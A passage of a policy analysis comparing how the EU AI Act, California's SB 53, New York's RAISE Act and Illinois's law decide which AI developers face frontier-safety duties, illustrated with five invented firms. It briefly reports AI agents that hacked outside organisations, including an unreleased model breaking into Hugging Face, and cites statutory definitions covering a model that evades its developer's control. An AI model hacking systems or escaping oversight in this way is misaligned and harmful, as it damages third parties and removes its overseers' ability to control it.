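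The regime's first public confrontation was with two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

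These cases exposed another difficulty with a definition based on the most advanced models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Huxiu points out that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was still in internal testing. If unreleased models do not count, then F(t) in the Act means the best model on the market, even when a company has a better one in its laboratory.

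The European Commission took a less restrictive position in early 2025. It noted that Article 55 expressly covers risks from the development of models with systemic risk, and it expected discussions with their providers to begin during development. That helps with a model that a company intends to sell, but it is much less clear that it helps with an experimental model the company never meant to release, which may be the most capable model in existence.

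### Firms A to E under the EU rules

The table applies the Act to the five invented firms, assuming all of them offer their models in the EU. The leader scores 100, the frontier band starts at 90 and the danger level is 80. The last two columns, one for each target the Commission might follow, show how it should classify each firm after hearing the firm's arguments and using its power to designate.

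| Firm | Capability | Training compute | Starting position | Outcome under a frontier-relative target | Outcome under a fixed-hazard target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10^27 | presumed covered | covered | covered |
| B | 95 | 3 × 10^26 | presumed covered | covered | covered |
| C | 84 | 3 × 10^24 | outside | outside | covered, by designation |
| D | 75 | 2 × 10^26 | presumed covered | released | released |
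| E | 88 | 2 × 10^25 | presumed covered | released | covered |

The Act has no revenue condition for entering the category, so B's small income and D's large one are irrelevant. D has a good case for leaving the category, because its model is neither near the frontier nor above the danger level. But D still has to notify the Commission and prove its case, and it has the extra duties until the Commission accepts its arguments.

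The presumption covers Firm E, and its open-source licence gives it no exemption. But its model is two points below the frontier band, so under the guidelines E could argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepted that argument, E would leave the category even though its model is eight points above the danger level and anyone could download it. The Commission could reject the argument by setting a wider margin for "most advanced", or it could release E and then designate it because of its impact. Either decision would be easier to defend if the Act specified a level of danger.

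C used less than a third of the compute that would trigger the presumption. It has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, but no Article 55 duty to test for dangerous abilities unless the Commission designates it. To designate it, the Commission would have to find C's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, although C is 16 points behind the leader. Ten thousand business customers might be enough to justify designation. The case would be harder to make if C had only a few hundred, even if one of them wanted to build a weapon.

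C might have avoided even the ordinary duties if it had used the same 3 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune E's published model instead of distilling A's. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For E's model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, so C would not count as a provider.

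Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would remove the presumption for E and keep it for D, the reverse of what anyone concerned about danger would want. Raising it to 4 × 10^26, to match the growth of the largest training runs, would leave only A above it. B would then lose the presumption despite being near the frontier, and the Commission would need a capability test to keep it in the systemic-risk category.

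If the threshold stays where it is and A releases a model that scores 106, the frontier band moves up to 96 and B falls just below it. B's existing model would probably remain in the category, because Article 52 gives B no clear way to have it removed. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, and only providers whose models the Commission has designated can request a reassessment.

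## Which target does California's SB 53 track?

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, states its target in its opening findings. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), legislation needs to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" without burdening smaller companies behind that frontier. The findings also state that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but leave that problem to later legislation.

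The stated target is therefore frontier-relative. But the trigger is a fixed number of operations, which can track the leading developers only if the legislature keeps changing it. Because the law also has a revenue condition, a high-revenue company with a mediocre model can face heavier duties than a small company with an excellent one.

### Who has which duties

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't get under the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to post-training.

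A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI.

| Duty or penalty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | ✓ | |
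| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and imminent dangers to life to a suitable authority within 24 hours | ✓ | |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | ✓ | |
| Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | ✓ | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | | ✓ |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | | ✓ |
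| Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | | ✓ |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | | ✓ |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | | ✓ |

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its clause on civil penalties names only large ones. A smaller developer that hides an incident therefore breaks the law without facing a fine under that clause, although an employee who suffers retaliation can still sue. The limit on penalties may be why *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers.

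The most demanding of these duties is the safety framework, in which a company must explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, protects unreleased weights and manages models that only its own staff use. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could in effect declare that it does almost nothing because it considers the risks unimportant. However, a company must keep the commitments it makes until it publishes a new version of the framework.

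A company cannot leave the lower tier by falling behind other developers, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, however old that model is. The revenue test, by contrast, is applied again each year. A company in the lower tier that first earns $600 million in 2027 takes on the heavier duties in 2028, even if its models haven't changed.

### A fixed number and a moving purpose

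Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether and how to update the three definitions. "Frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", "frontier developer" to companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those that are also well-resourced. None of these three instructions mentions danger.

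SB 53's threshold has so far stayed closer to this purpose than the EU's has. When Newsom signed the law, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold was one fifth of it. If the largest run of 2026 used 1.3 × 10^27, as the LessWrong estimate suggests, the threshold is now one thirteenth. But if the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will be less than one hundredth of the largest by the end of 2028. The law will then cover developers far behind the leaders, which the legislature wanted to avoid.

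Suppose the Department used its first report, due by 1 January 2027, to recommend a corrected threshold. Restoring the ratio of one fifth would require a threshold of about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Matching the capability that 10^26 operations produced in September 2025 would require one of about 2.5 × 10^25, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. After 15 months, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of ten.

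Commentators explain the annual review in ways that support opposite changes to the threshold. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick sees the review as a response to "scope creep", since more and more models will cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Singer and Phillips-Robins see the review as a response to efficiency gains that could let developers train more capable and riskier models below 10^26 operations. That is a reason to lower the threshold.

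The second explanation has support from legislative staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, introduces the review by observing that a model capable of catastrophic harm may take less compute as training becomes more efficient. But a committee analysis carries less weight than the statute, which calls for definitions that apply at the frontier. Orrick's reading fits that text better. The Department may still warn legislators about dangerous models that are less advanced than the leading ones, because it must assess all evidence relevant to the law's purposes. But it can't easily present a lower threshold as keeping the definition "at the frontier".

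### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 also contains a fixed level of harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
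- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

These figures stay the same however far the leaders advance. They determine what a covered company has to assess, but they do not affect which companies the law covers. Under the definition, only a frontier developer's frontier model can create a "catastrophic risk". If Firm E's model helped somebody kill a thousand people, the event would not meet the definition, because E trained the model with too little compute. Nor would anyone have to report it as a "critical safety incident".

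For the companies it does cover, SB 53 resembles the EU's Code of Practice. Each large developer in effect chooses its own values of H, because it must describe the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute excludes risks from information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A leading developer can therefore dismiss a danger because a textbook contains the same instructions, but it must keep assessing the danger as the capability spreads to other models, even open-weight ones.

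The definition is narrower for hacking than for weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely supervises a model as it breaks into a hospital's network, the attack may fall outside the definition, whatever the damage. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported attacks in which people used AI tools, and many of these could also fall outside it. An earlier draft of the bill included models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

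### How the bill became narrower

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that "smaller, specialized models" might be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He worried that a law aimed only at the most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security. This is an argument for a fixed-hazard target, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves out smaller, specialized models.

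In between, he commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose advice on thresholds the Assembly committee quotes at length. The report concludes that no single metric suits every policy. It suggests that training compute, if legislators use it at all, might work best as "an initial filter" to find companies that deserve closer scrutiny. It cites the EU's AI Act as a law that does not rely on compute alone. It also recommends that legislators be able to replace the metric, as well as change its value.

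In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) had praised a draft of the report for recognising that AI models and their risks vary so much that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but Arnold and Bernardo offered them as their own opinions, not the Institute's.

Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53, previously a more modest bill, around the report's recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the new version as a requirement for the largest AI companies. The text of 8 July 2025 had one tier, which covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine that tier by regulation.

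The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained in July that the Attorney General could not use this power to add developers that were less well-resourced or significantly behind the frontier. If such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage it. The July text thus combined a frontier-relative rule with a formal process for warning the legislature about dangers behind the frontier.

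The committee was uneasy about relying on compute alone and cited the California Report's remark about an initial filter. It therefore added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently suggested in its own proposal. This protected small companies but did little to answer the report's criticism, because an initial filter is meant to be followed by a closer look at the model, and revenue measures only the size of the company.

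The amendments of 5 September changed the bill's scope in four ways:

- **Revenue.** The threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- **Tiers.** Frontier developers with less revenue received the lighter duties.
- **Models.** The bill no longer covered a large developer's models below 10^26 operations.
- **Updates.** The Attorney General lost the power to change the definition, and the Department of Technology received the task of writing an annual report instead.

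The committee described these changes as a response to the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. But the September version also extended the lighter duties to companies that had trained a frontier model but earned $100 million or less, which would have had no duties under the July amendments. Companies earning between $100 million and $500 million gained most, because they moved from the heavier duties to the lighter ones.

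The exclusion of smaller models has received less attention than the revenue figure, but it may matter more as distillation improves. Suppose Firm A distils its best model into a small one that scores 84, using 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the July text, A would have had to cover the small model in its safety protocol or explain why it posed no material catastrophic risk. The enacted law requires a framework only for A's frontier models, so A can leave out the small model even though it is above the danger level. The one exception is the whistleblower rules, which protect A's safety staff if they report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models.

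The September amendments also removed the warning system. The Department's instructions don't require it to report on dangerous developers behind the frontier. On these developers, SB 53 retains only the finding that they may need "additional legislation" one day.

### The Department's first review

The California Department of Technology invited public comments on the three definitions through an online form until 1 June 2026. The entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in the state's register of agency reports lists 1 January 2027 as the first deadline and showed no report filed by August 2026. No draft appears to have come out by early December.

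The statute lists what the Department must consider:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
3. whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them
4. how simple the test is
5. whether outsiders can verify the result

The last three are similar to the criteria the California Report uses to compare thresholds. Training compute meets them better than capability tests do, although the leading companies' secrecy has made compute harder for outsiders to verify.

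These criteria also make the law's purpose harder to achieve. The simplest frontier-relative rule would cover every model within some factor, such as ten, of the largest training run to date. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model was covered if a competitor's run was secret, and nobody outside the two companies could check. The Department could instead recommend a new fixed number each January, though the old one would stay in force until the legislature passed a bill. ARI thinks California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year, could do this, but doubts that Congress could.

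Federal policy may complicate the choice, because the Department must align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that definition is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If the federal government adopted a definition based on dangerous capability, perhaps using cyber tests like those under Executive Order 14409, the definition might cover a company that was behind the frontier but had a dangerous model. The Department would then have to decide whether the definition was consistent with a law meant to spare companies behind the frontier.

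Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that whom to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Two of the writers had leading roles in the California Report, and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies with the relevant expertise design their own safeguards and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims.

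If the aim is to gather evidence, it makes sense to start with the leaders, since new dangers should usually appear in their models first. That is a weaker reason to leave followers out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws, a risk that was hypothetical until recently. Followers' open-weight models can now build working exploits too, and a leader's disclosures can't show how well a follower's safeguards work or what people do with a model after downloading it.

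SB 53's definitions will matter more if California attaches heavier duties to them. On 18 November 2026 the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The Attorney General and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). A company that SB 53 covers by mistake currently has to write documents, but mandatory standards could force it to change or delay a harmless product.

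### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run and later modifications. It is less clear whether the start-up is a frontier developer, because the definition requires that the developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specification for a frontier model.

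On a narrow reading, only the operations the start-up ran itself count. These come to one hundredth of the threshold, so it has no duties. On a broad reading, the operations in the original run also count towards the start-up's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run.

The narrow reading is more convincing. Under the broad one, everyone who trained a frontier model would automatically meet the extra condition on computing power, making it redundant. The narrow reading also fits the aim of sparing small companies. In favour of the broad reading, the rule on fine-tuning refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the same developer built it. The statute also calls for liberal interpretation to achieve its purposes, but those purposes support both readings.

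Under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. Firm E's published model took 2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose another company downloads it and adds 9 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. But neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report on the model or its accidents. In the EU, the second company would count as the provider of a new model, since its modification took far more than a third of the original compute.

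A developer that releases a frontier model's weights must publish its report by the time of release, because making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it. The developer must also report critical safety incidents that involve "its frontier models". The statute does not specify whether a copy is still the original developer's model after someone else removes its safeguards.

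In distillation, a student model trained from scratch has its own original training run, which does not include the teacher's. SB 53's list of what to count also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the recitals of the EU's AI Act include it.

### The five firms in California

The table shows how SB 53 would apply to the invented firms, assuming they all do business in California. As before, the frontier band starts at 90 and the danger level is 80.

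| Firm | Capability | Training compute | Annual revenue | Duties under SB 53 | In the frontier band | Above the danger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10^27 | $20 billion | full | yes | yes |
| B | 95 | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | lighter | yes | yes |
| C | 84 | 3 × 10^24 | $50 million | none | no | yes |
| D | 75 | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | full | no | no |
| E | 88 | 2 × 10^25 | $200 million | none | no | yes |

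Firm D has the weakest model of the five but the same duties as Firm A, the leader. It has to publish a framework and summarise its tests for catastrophic risk, and it can be fined if it breaks its own commitments. Firm B, which has the second-best model, has to publish little more than a description of it. Neither target would justify treating D more strictly than B. The difference comes entirely from the revenue condition, which measures how easily a company can afford compliance.

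C and E have models above the danger level and no duties. California cannot designate them individually, as the European Commission could, and D has no procedure for showing that its model is harmless or far behind the frontier. This makes SB 53 more certain, because each firm can work out its position from two numbers, but nobody can correct a mistake about a single firm without changing the definition for all of them.

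Raising the threshold to 2.6 × 10^26 would restore its original position relative to the largest run. This would remove D and keep A and B, so the law would cover exactly the firms in the frontier band, although B would still have only the lighter duties. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25 to hold capability fixed would add no firms, because C and E both used less compute than that.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would bring E under the law. But E earns $200 million a year, so it would have only the lighter duties and would face no fines for ignoring them. It would have to publish the languages its model supports, but not whether the model can help somebody make a weapon. To deal with dangerous models behind the frontier, California would have to change the revenue condition as well as the compute threshold. Even then, the law would not cover C unless it also tested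 what a model can do.

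## Which target does New York's RAISE Act track?

New York's legislature came closer than California's to covering models like Firm C's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed in June 2025, covered some models because of the model they had learned from, even if their own training took little compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed that provision. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has the same compute and revenue triggers as SB 53. It lacks California's statement that the law should track the frontier, so New York's target is less clear.

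### Two ways to be a frontier model

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The bill defined compute cost as the price of the final training run at average American cloud rates when training began, which excluded experiments and failed runs. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill, predicted that the $100 million condition would matter most in the first definition and would limit it to a handful of leading companies.

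That condition would also have slowly updated the threshold. Once a run of 10^26 operations costs less than $100 million, the cost test is the stricter of the two, and Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of that cost was already about $70 million in 2024. From then on, the number of operations needed to reach $100 million rises as computation gets cheaper, by about 1.49-fold a year on Epoch AI's figure. The leaders' largest runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold would have fallen behind them, but it would still have moved in the direction a frontier-relative target requires, without a new law.

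A compute threshold misses models like C's, which get most of their ability from a teacher. The second definition, the distillation clause, used the teacher's compute instead. It also required the student to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so that a failed attempt at imitation would not count.

This test compared the student model with its teacher rather than with a level of danger, so it was still not a fixed-hazard test. Under it, a company that spent $6 million distilling Firm D's mediocre model would also have made a frontier model.

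The clause also had several gaps:

- It covered only supervised learning, in which a student learns from examples. A developer that used a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, and trained on the grades, might have fallen outside it.
- The student had to be smaller than the teacher, although leading companies often keep the size of their models secret.
- The teacher had to meet the first definition, so a model distilled from C's model would not have counted.
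- The $5 million floor would soon have been too high. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and computation gets 1.49 times cheaper, a student that costs $6 million today will cost less than $5 million in about six weeks.

### Why Firm C still had no duties

The original act imposed duties only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. C's model was a frontier model, assuming that a score of 84 is "similar" to A's 100, but C had spent only $6 million, so it had no duties under the act. It would have had to train 17 such models to become a large developer.

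The spending condition excluded only companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because any company that had trained a model under the first definition had already spent more than $100 million on a single run. An earlier New York State Senate text of the bill also set a $100 million minimum for total spending, so the exemption for small distillers does not look like a late concession.

The clause did impose two duties on the large developers. If A distilled its best model into a small one that cost as much as C's and scored 84, A had to cover the small model in its safety protocol and keep records of its tests. SB 53 lets A leave such a model out of its framework.

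The second effect was indirect. A's protocol had to describe how A tested whether others could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because some distilled models counted as frontier models, A had to consider what a company like C might make from its model's answers. New York thus made A, the company best able to notice and block large-scale copying, partly responsible for C's model.

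### What the governor and the legislature agreed

In New York, a governor can sign a bill in return for a promise that the legislature will pass specific changes in a separate bill. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with the text of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a version that took much of its text from SB 53 and kept some of New York's provisions.

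In her approval memorandum, Governor Hochul objected that the original act would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 also aimed to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as quoted in the National Law Review.

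| Who or what the law covers | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained directly | more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million | more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Distilled models | compute cost above $5 million, if the teacher met the first test | only if they pass 10^26 operations themselves |
| Companies with full duties | those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models | frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates |
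| Companies with lighter duties | none | all other frontier developers |

Neither reason for the deal concerned distillation in particular. The National Law Review described the agreement before the amendments passed and still listed distilled models among those the law would cover. The distillation clause probably disappeared because California's definition had no equivalent, rather than because anyone had shown it would do harm.

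Replacing compute spending with revenue in the threshold may matter more for the leading companies. MultiState concludes that both versions of the act cover the most advanced developers. That is true of established companies, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers now has only the lighter duties.

The amended act also does not specify which target it tracks. None of the ten findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's aim of tracking the frontier or its warning about models behind the frontier. The findings refer to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks" and to care in proportion to foreseeable risks. This language fits a fixed-hazard target a little better than a frontier-relative one. But the findings do not specify a level of capability, and under the act's definitions, a model's danger does not affect whether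 the law covers it.

### What New York kept

The two states impose very similar duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical. New York differs more on exemptions and registration.

The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests this limit may help the law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine restricting state laws that burden interstate trade. The act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. Neither a frontier-relative nor a fixed-hazard target would justify these exemptions, since a university's model could be as advanced or as dangerous as a company's.

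New York also requires large frontier developers to register. From January, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), will publish a list of those that have filed. It had opened registration by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

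Leading companies keep their training compute secret, so the list will be some of the first official evidence of which companies these laws cover. But it will omit companies below the revenue threshold and need not include how much compute any company used.

### Can the new office change the definitions?

The act gives DIGIT no express power to change the compute or revenue thresholds. Under section 1429 of the amended text from the New York State Senate, DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article" and consider additional reporting requirements. A rule that changed the compute threshold from 10^26 to another number would contradict the statute rather than implement it.

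The office could still settle some doubtful cases, such as whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original training run as its own. It could hardly bring C under the law this way, because C's training compute would have to be more than 33 times larger to pass the threshold. It also could not easily require A to report on its small distilled models, because section 1425 limits the whole article to frontier models.

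From 1 January 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the act. California's Department of Technology must recommend definitions that stay at the frontier, but New York's office has no such instruction. It could propose raising the compute threshold to keep up with the leading developers, lowering it to keep covering models of a given capability as they need less compute, or restoring the distillation clause. The legislature would decide whether to adopt any recommended change.

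### Firms A to E under both versions

The table assumes that all five firms operate in New York and that E trained its model without distillation. C paid $6 million for 3 × 10^24 operations. At the same price per operation, training would have cost about $2 billion for A, $600 million for B and $400 million for D, so all three meet the original act's cost and spending tests.

| Firm | Capability | Original act | Amended act | In the frontier band | Above the danger level |
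|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | full duties | full duties | yes | yes |
| B | 95 | full duties | lighter duties | yes | yes |
| C | 84 | none, though its model counts as a frontier model | none | no | yes |
| D | 75 | full duties | full duties | no | no |
| E | 88 | none | none | no | yes |

The amendment changes only B's duties, moving it to the lighter tier. The original act treated both firms in the frontier band alike, and its one mistake was including D. The amended act still includes D and now treats the two frontier firms differently, so it fits a frontier-relative target less well than the original did.

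For a fixed-hazard target, B's lighter duties are also a loss, because its model is above the danger level. C and E remain outside. Removing the distillation clause does not show in the table because it immediately affects A, which no longer has to cover its own small model or consider what C might make from A's answers.

C also becomes harder to cover later. Under the original act, the legislature could have covered C by lowering the $100 million spending condition to $5 million. Now it would also need to write a new definition of a frontier model. Covering E would have required a different change under either version, because E neither copied a frontier model nor used enough compute to pass the threshold.

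The RAISE Act 2.0, proposed in late October 2026, would partly restore the original approach by covering frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the aim is to close a possible gap for well-funded companies without public products. B would qualify if its other development costs exceeded $400 million. C and E almost certainly would not, because a billion-dollar threshold selects companies by their resources, not by what their models can do.

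### Illinois and the case for a common definition

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same triggers of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and has no distillation clause. Large developers must register from January 2027. From 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

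One sentence in the Illinois act does concern less advanced models. It encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models. A could volunteer a report about its small distilled model, but the sentence does not cover C or E.

The three laws create what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "a de facto national compliance standard". A developer can use two numbers to determine whether it is covered in all three states, and can reuse most of its documents. The shared definitions also weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, although Levi and colleagues still see one emerging.

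Removing the distillation clause made this standard simpler. Companies often distil their large models into cheaper products, and only New York would have required safety records for those that cost more than $5 million to make. The clause also loosely covered "any supervised learning technique" that used a larger model's output. Because text from AI models is now common on the web, a developer might have trained on it without trying to copy anyone, and a regulator would have struggled to prove which model it came from.

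These are good reasons to narrow the clause rather than delete it. New York could have limited the clause to deliberate, large-scale training on one model's answers. Under the original spending condition, the clause would have added almost no companies to those already covered, so the states could still have agreed on which companies to regulate.

The legislature also deleted the clause just when it could have become more useful. Under the original act, a company was either a large developer or exempt, but the amendments added a lighter tier for companies with little revenue. If the legislature had kept distilled models in the definition and counted their makers as frontier developers, C would have had to publish basic facts about its model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. C would still have faced no fines under the main penalty clause, which applies only to large developers.

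A common definition also makes later corrections harder. The state agencies' first reports to their legislatures are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. The first state to restore a distillation clause or move the compute threshold would break the common standard, so each legislature has a reason to wait for the others.

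## Should the duties follow the leaders or cover every model above a danger level?

Supporters of either target could agree that Firm D, whose large training run produced a mediocre model, should not have the same duties as the leader. They would disagree about Firms C and E. A law meant for the leaders should leave both out because they are behind, but a law meant to prevent a known danger needs to cover them because either firm's model could help somebody cause it. The choice depends partly on facts such as how fast society can prepare for a new capability and how many developers a government can reach.

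### The case for following the leaders

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the original case for starting with the leaders. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as training grows, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared suddenly in several language models, though researchers dispute how to interpret this. Nobody can test a model on every possible task either, so the contributors concluded that regulators should watch the models that go beyond all earlier ones, which are the most likely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to look for. As a rough way to find these models, the paper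 mentioned a threshold of 10^26 training operations, perhaps more than any existing model had used. President Biden's executive order adopted the same figure three months later.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, turns this idea into a procedure. The regulator sets a line just above the current generation's training compute, has every model above it tested for dangerous abilities, and raises the line if the tests find none. Heim and Koessler likewise expect a precautionary threshold to rise as regulators learn which models are harmless.

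Events since then support the prediction about where new dangers appear. The jump in hacking ability in April 2026 came from two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and closed models solved Irregular's attack scenarios before any open-weight model did. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that a model can gain a dangerous ability after it has fallen behind, because users keep finding better ways to prompt old models and connect them to tools. Specialised models can also be dangerous. For example, a drug-discovery system proposed more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules when researchers asked it to. Anderljung and colleagues left such models out of their definition and thought more targeted laws should deal with them.

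Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, observe that many safety practices are new and that a detailed rule could soon be out of date. They recommend starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and having regulators closely examine how each company applies them. This takes skilled officials, who are scarce, and companies that can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Both conditions are easier to meet if the duties apply only to a short list of large firms.

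The argument weakens as a danger becomes familiar, however. Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to rely more on specific rules over time and note that such rules are easier to enforce. Once officials know how to test whether a model helps people make a particular weapon, they can write down the test and the required safeguard and apply both to many firms. Although a shortage of experts is a good reason to limit open-ended supervision to the leaders, it is a much weaker reason to exempt followers from a simple rule.

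Broad coverage also raises costs for companies. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and adds that a law covering hundreds of models would no longer be an exceptional regime for exceptional systems. Transformer predicts that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be "a death knell for many startups".

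That prediction assumes that every model would need the full set of tests. A regulator could instead screen models in stages, as Hobbhahn and his co-authors propose for the EU, so that most would need only a cheap general test. Even the harder tests need not cost much to run. At advertised prices, running GLM-5.2 through ten full-length attempts on AISI's simulated network would cost about $460 in fees. Building the tests and interpreting the results costs far more, but a regulator can spread that cost over all the models it examines.

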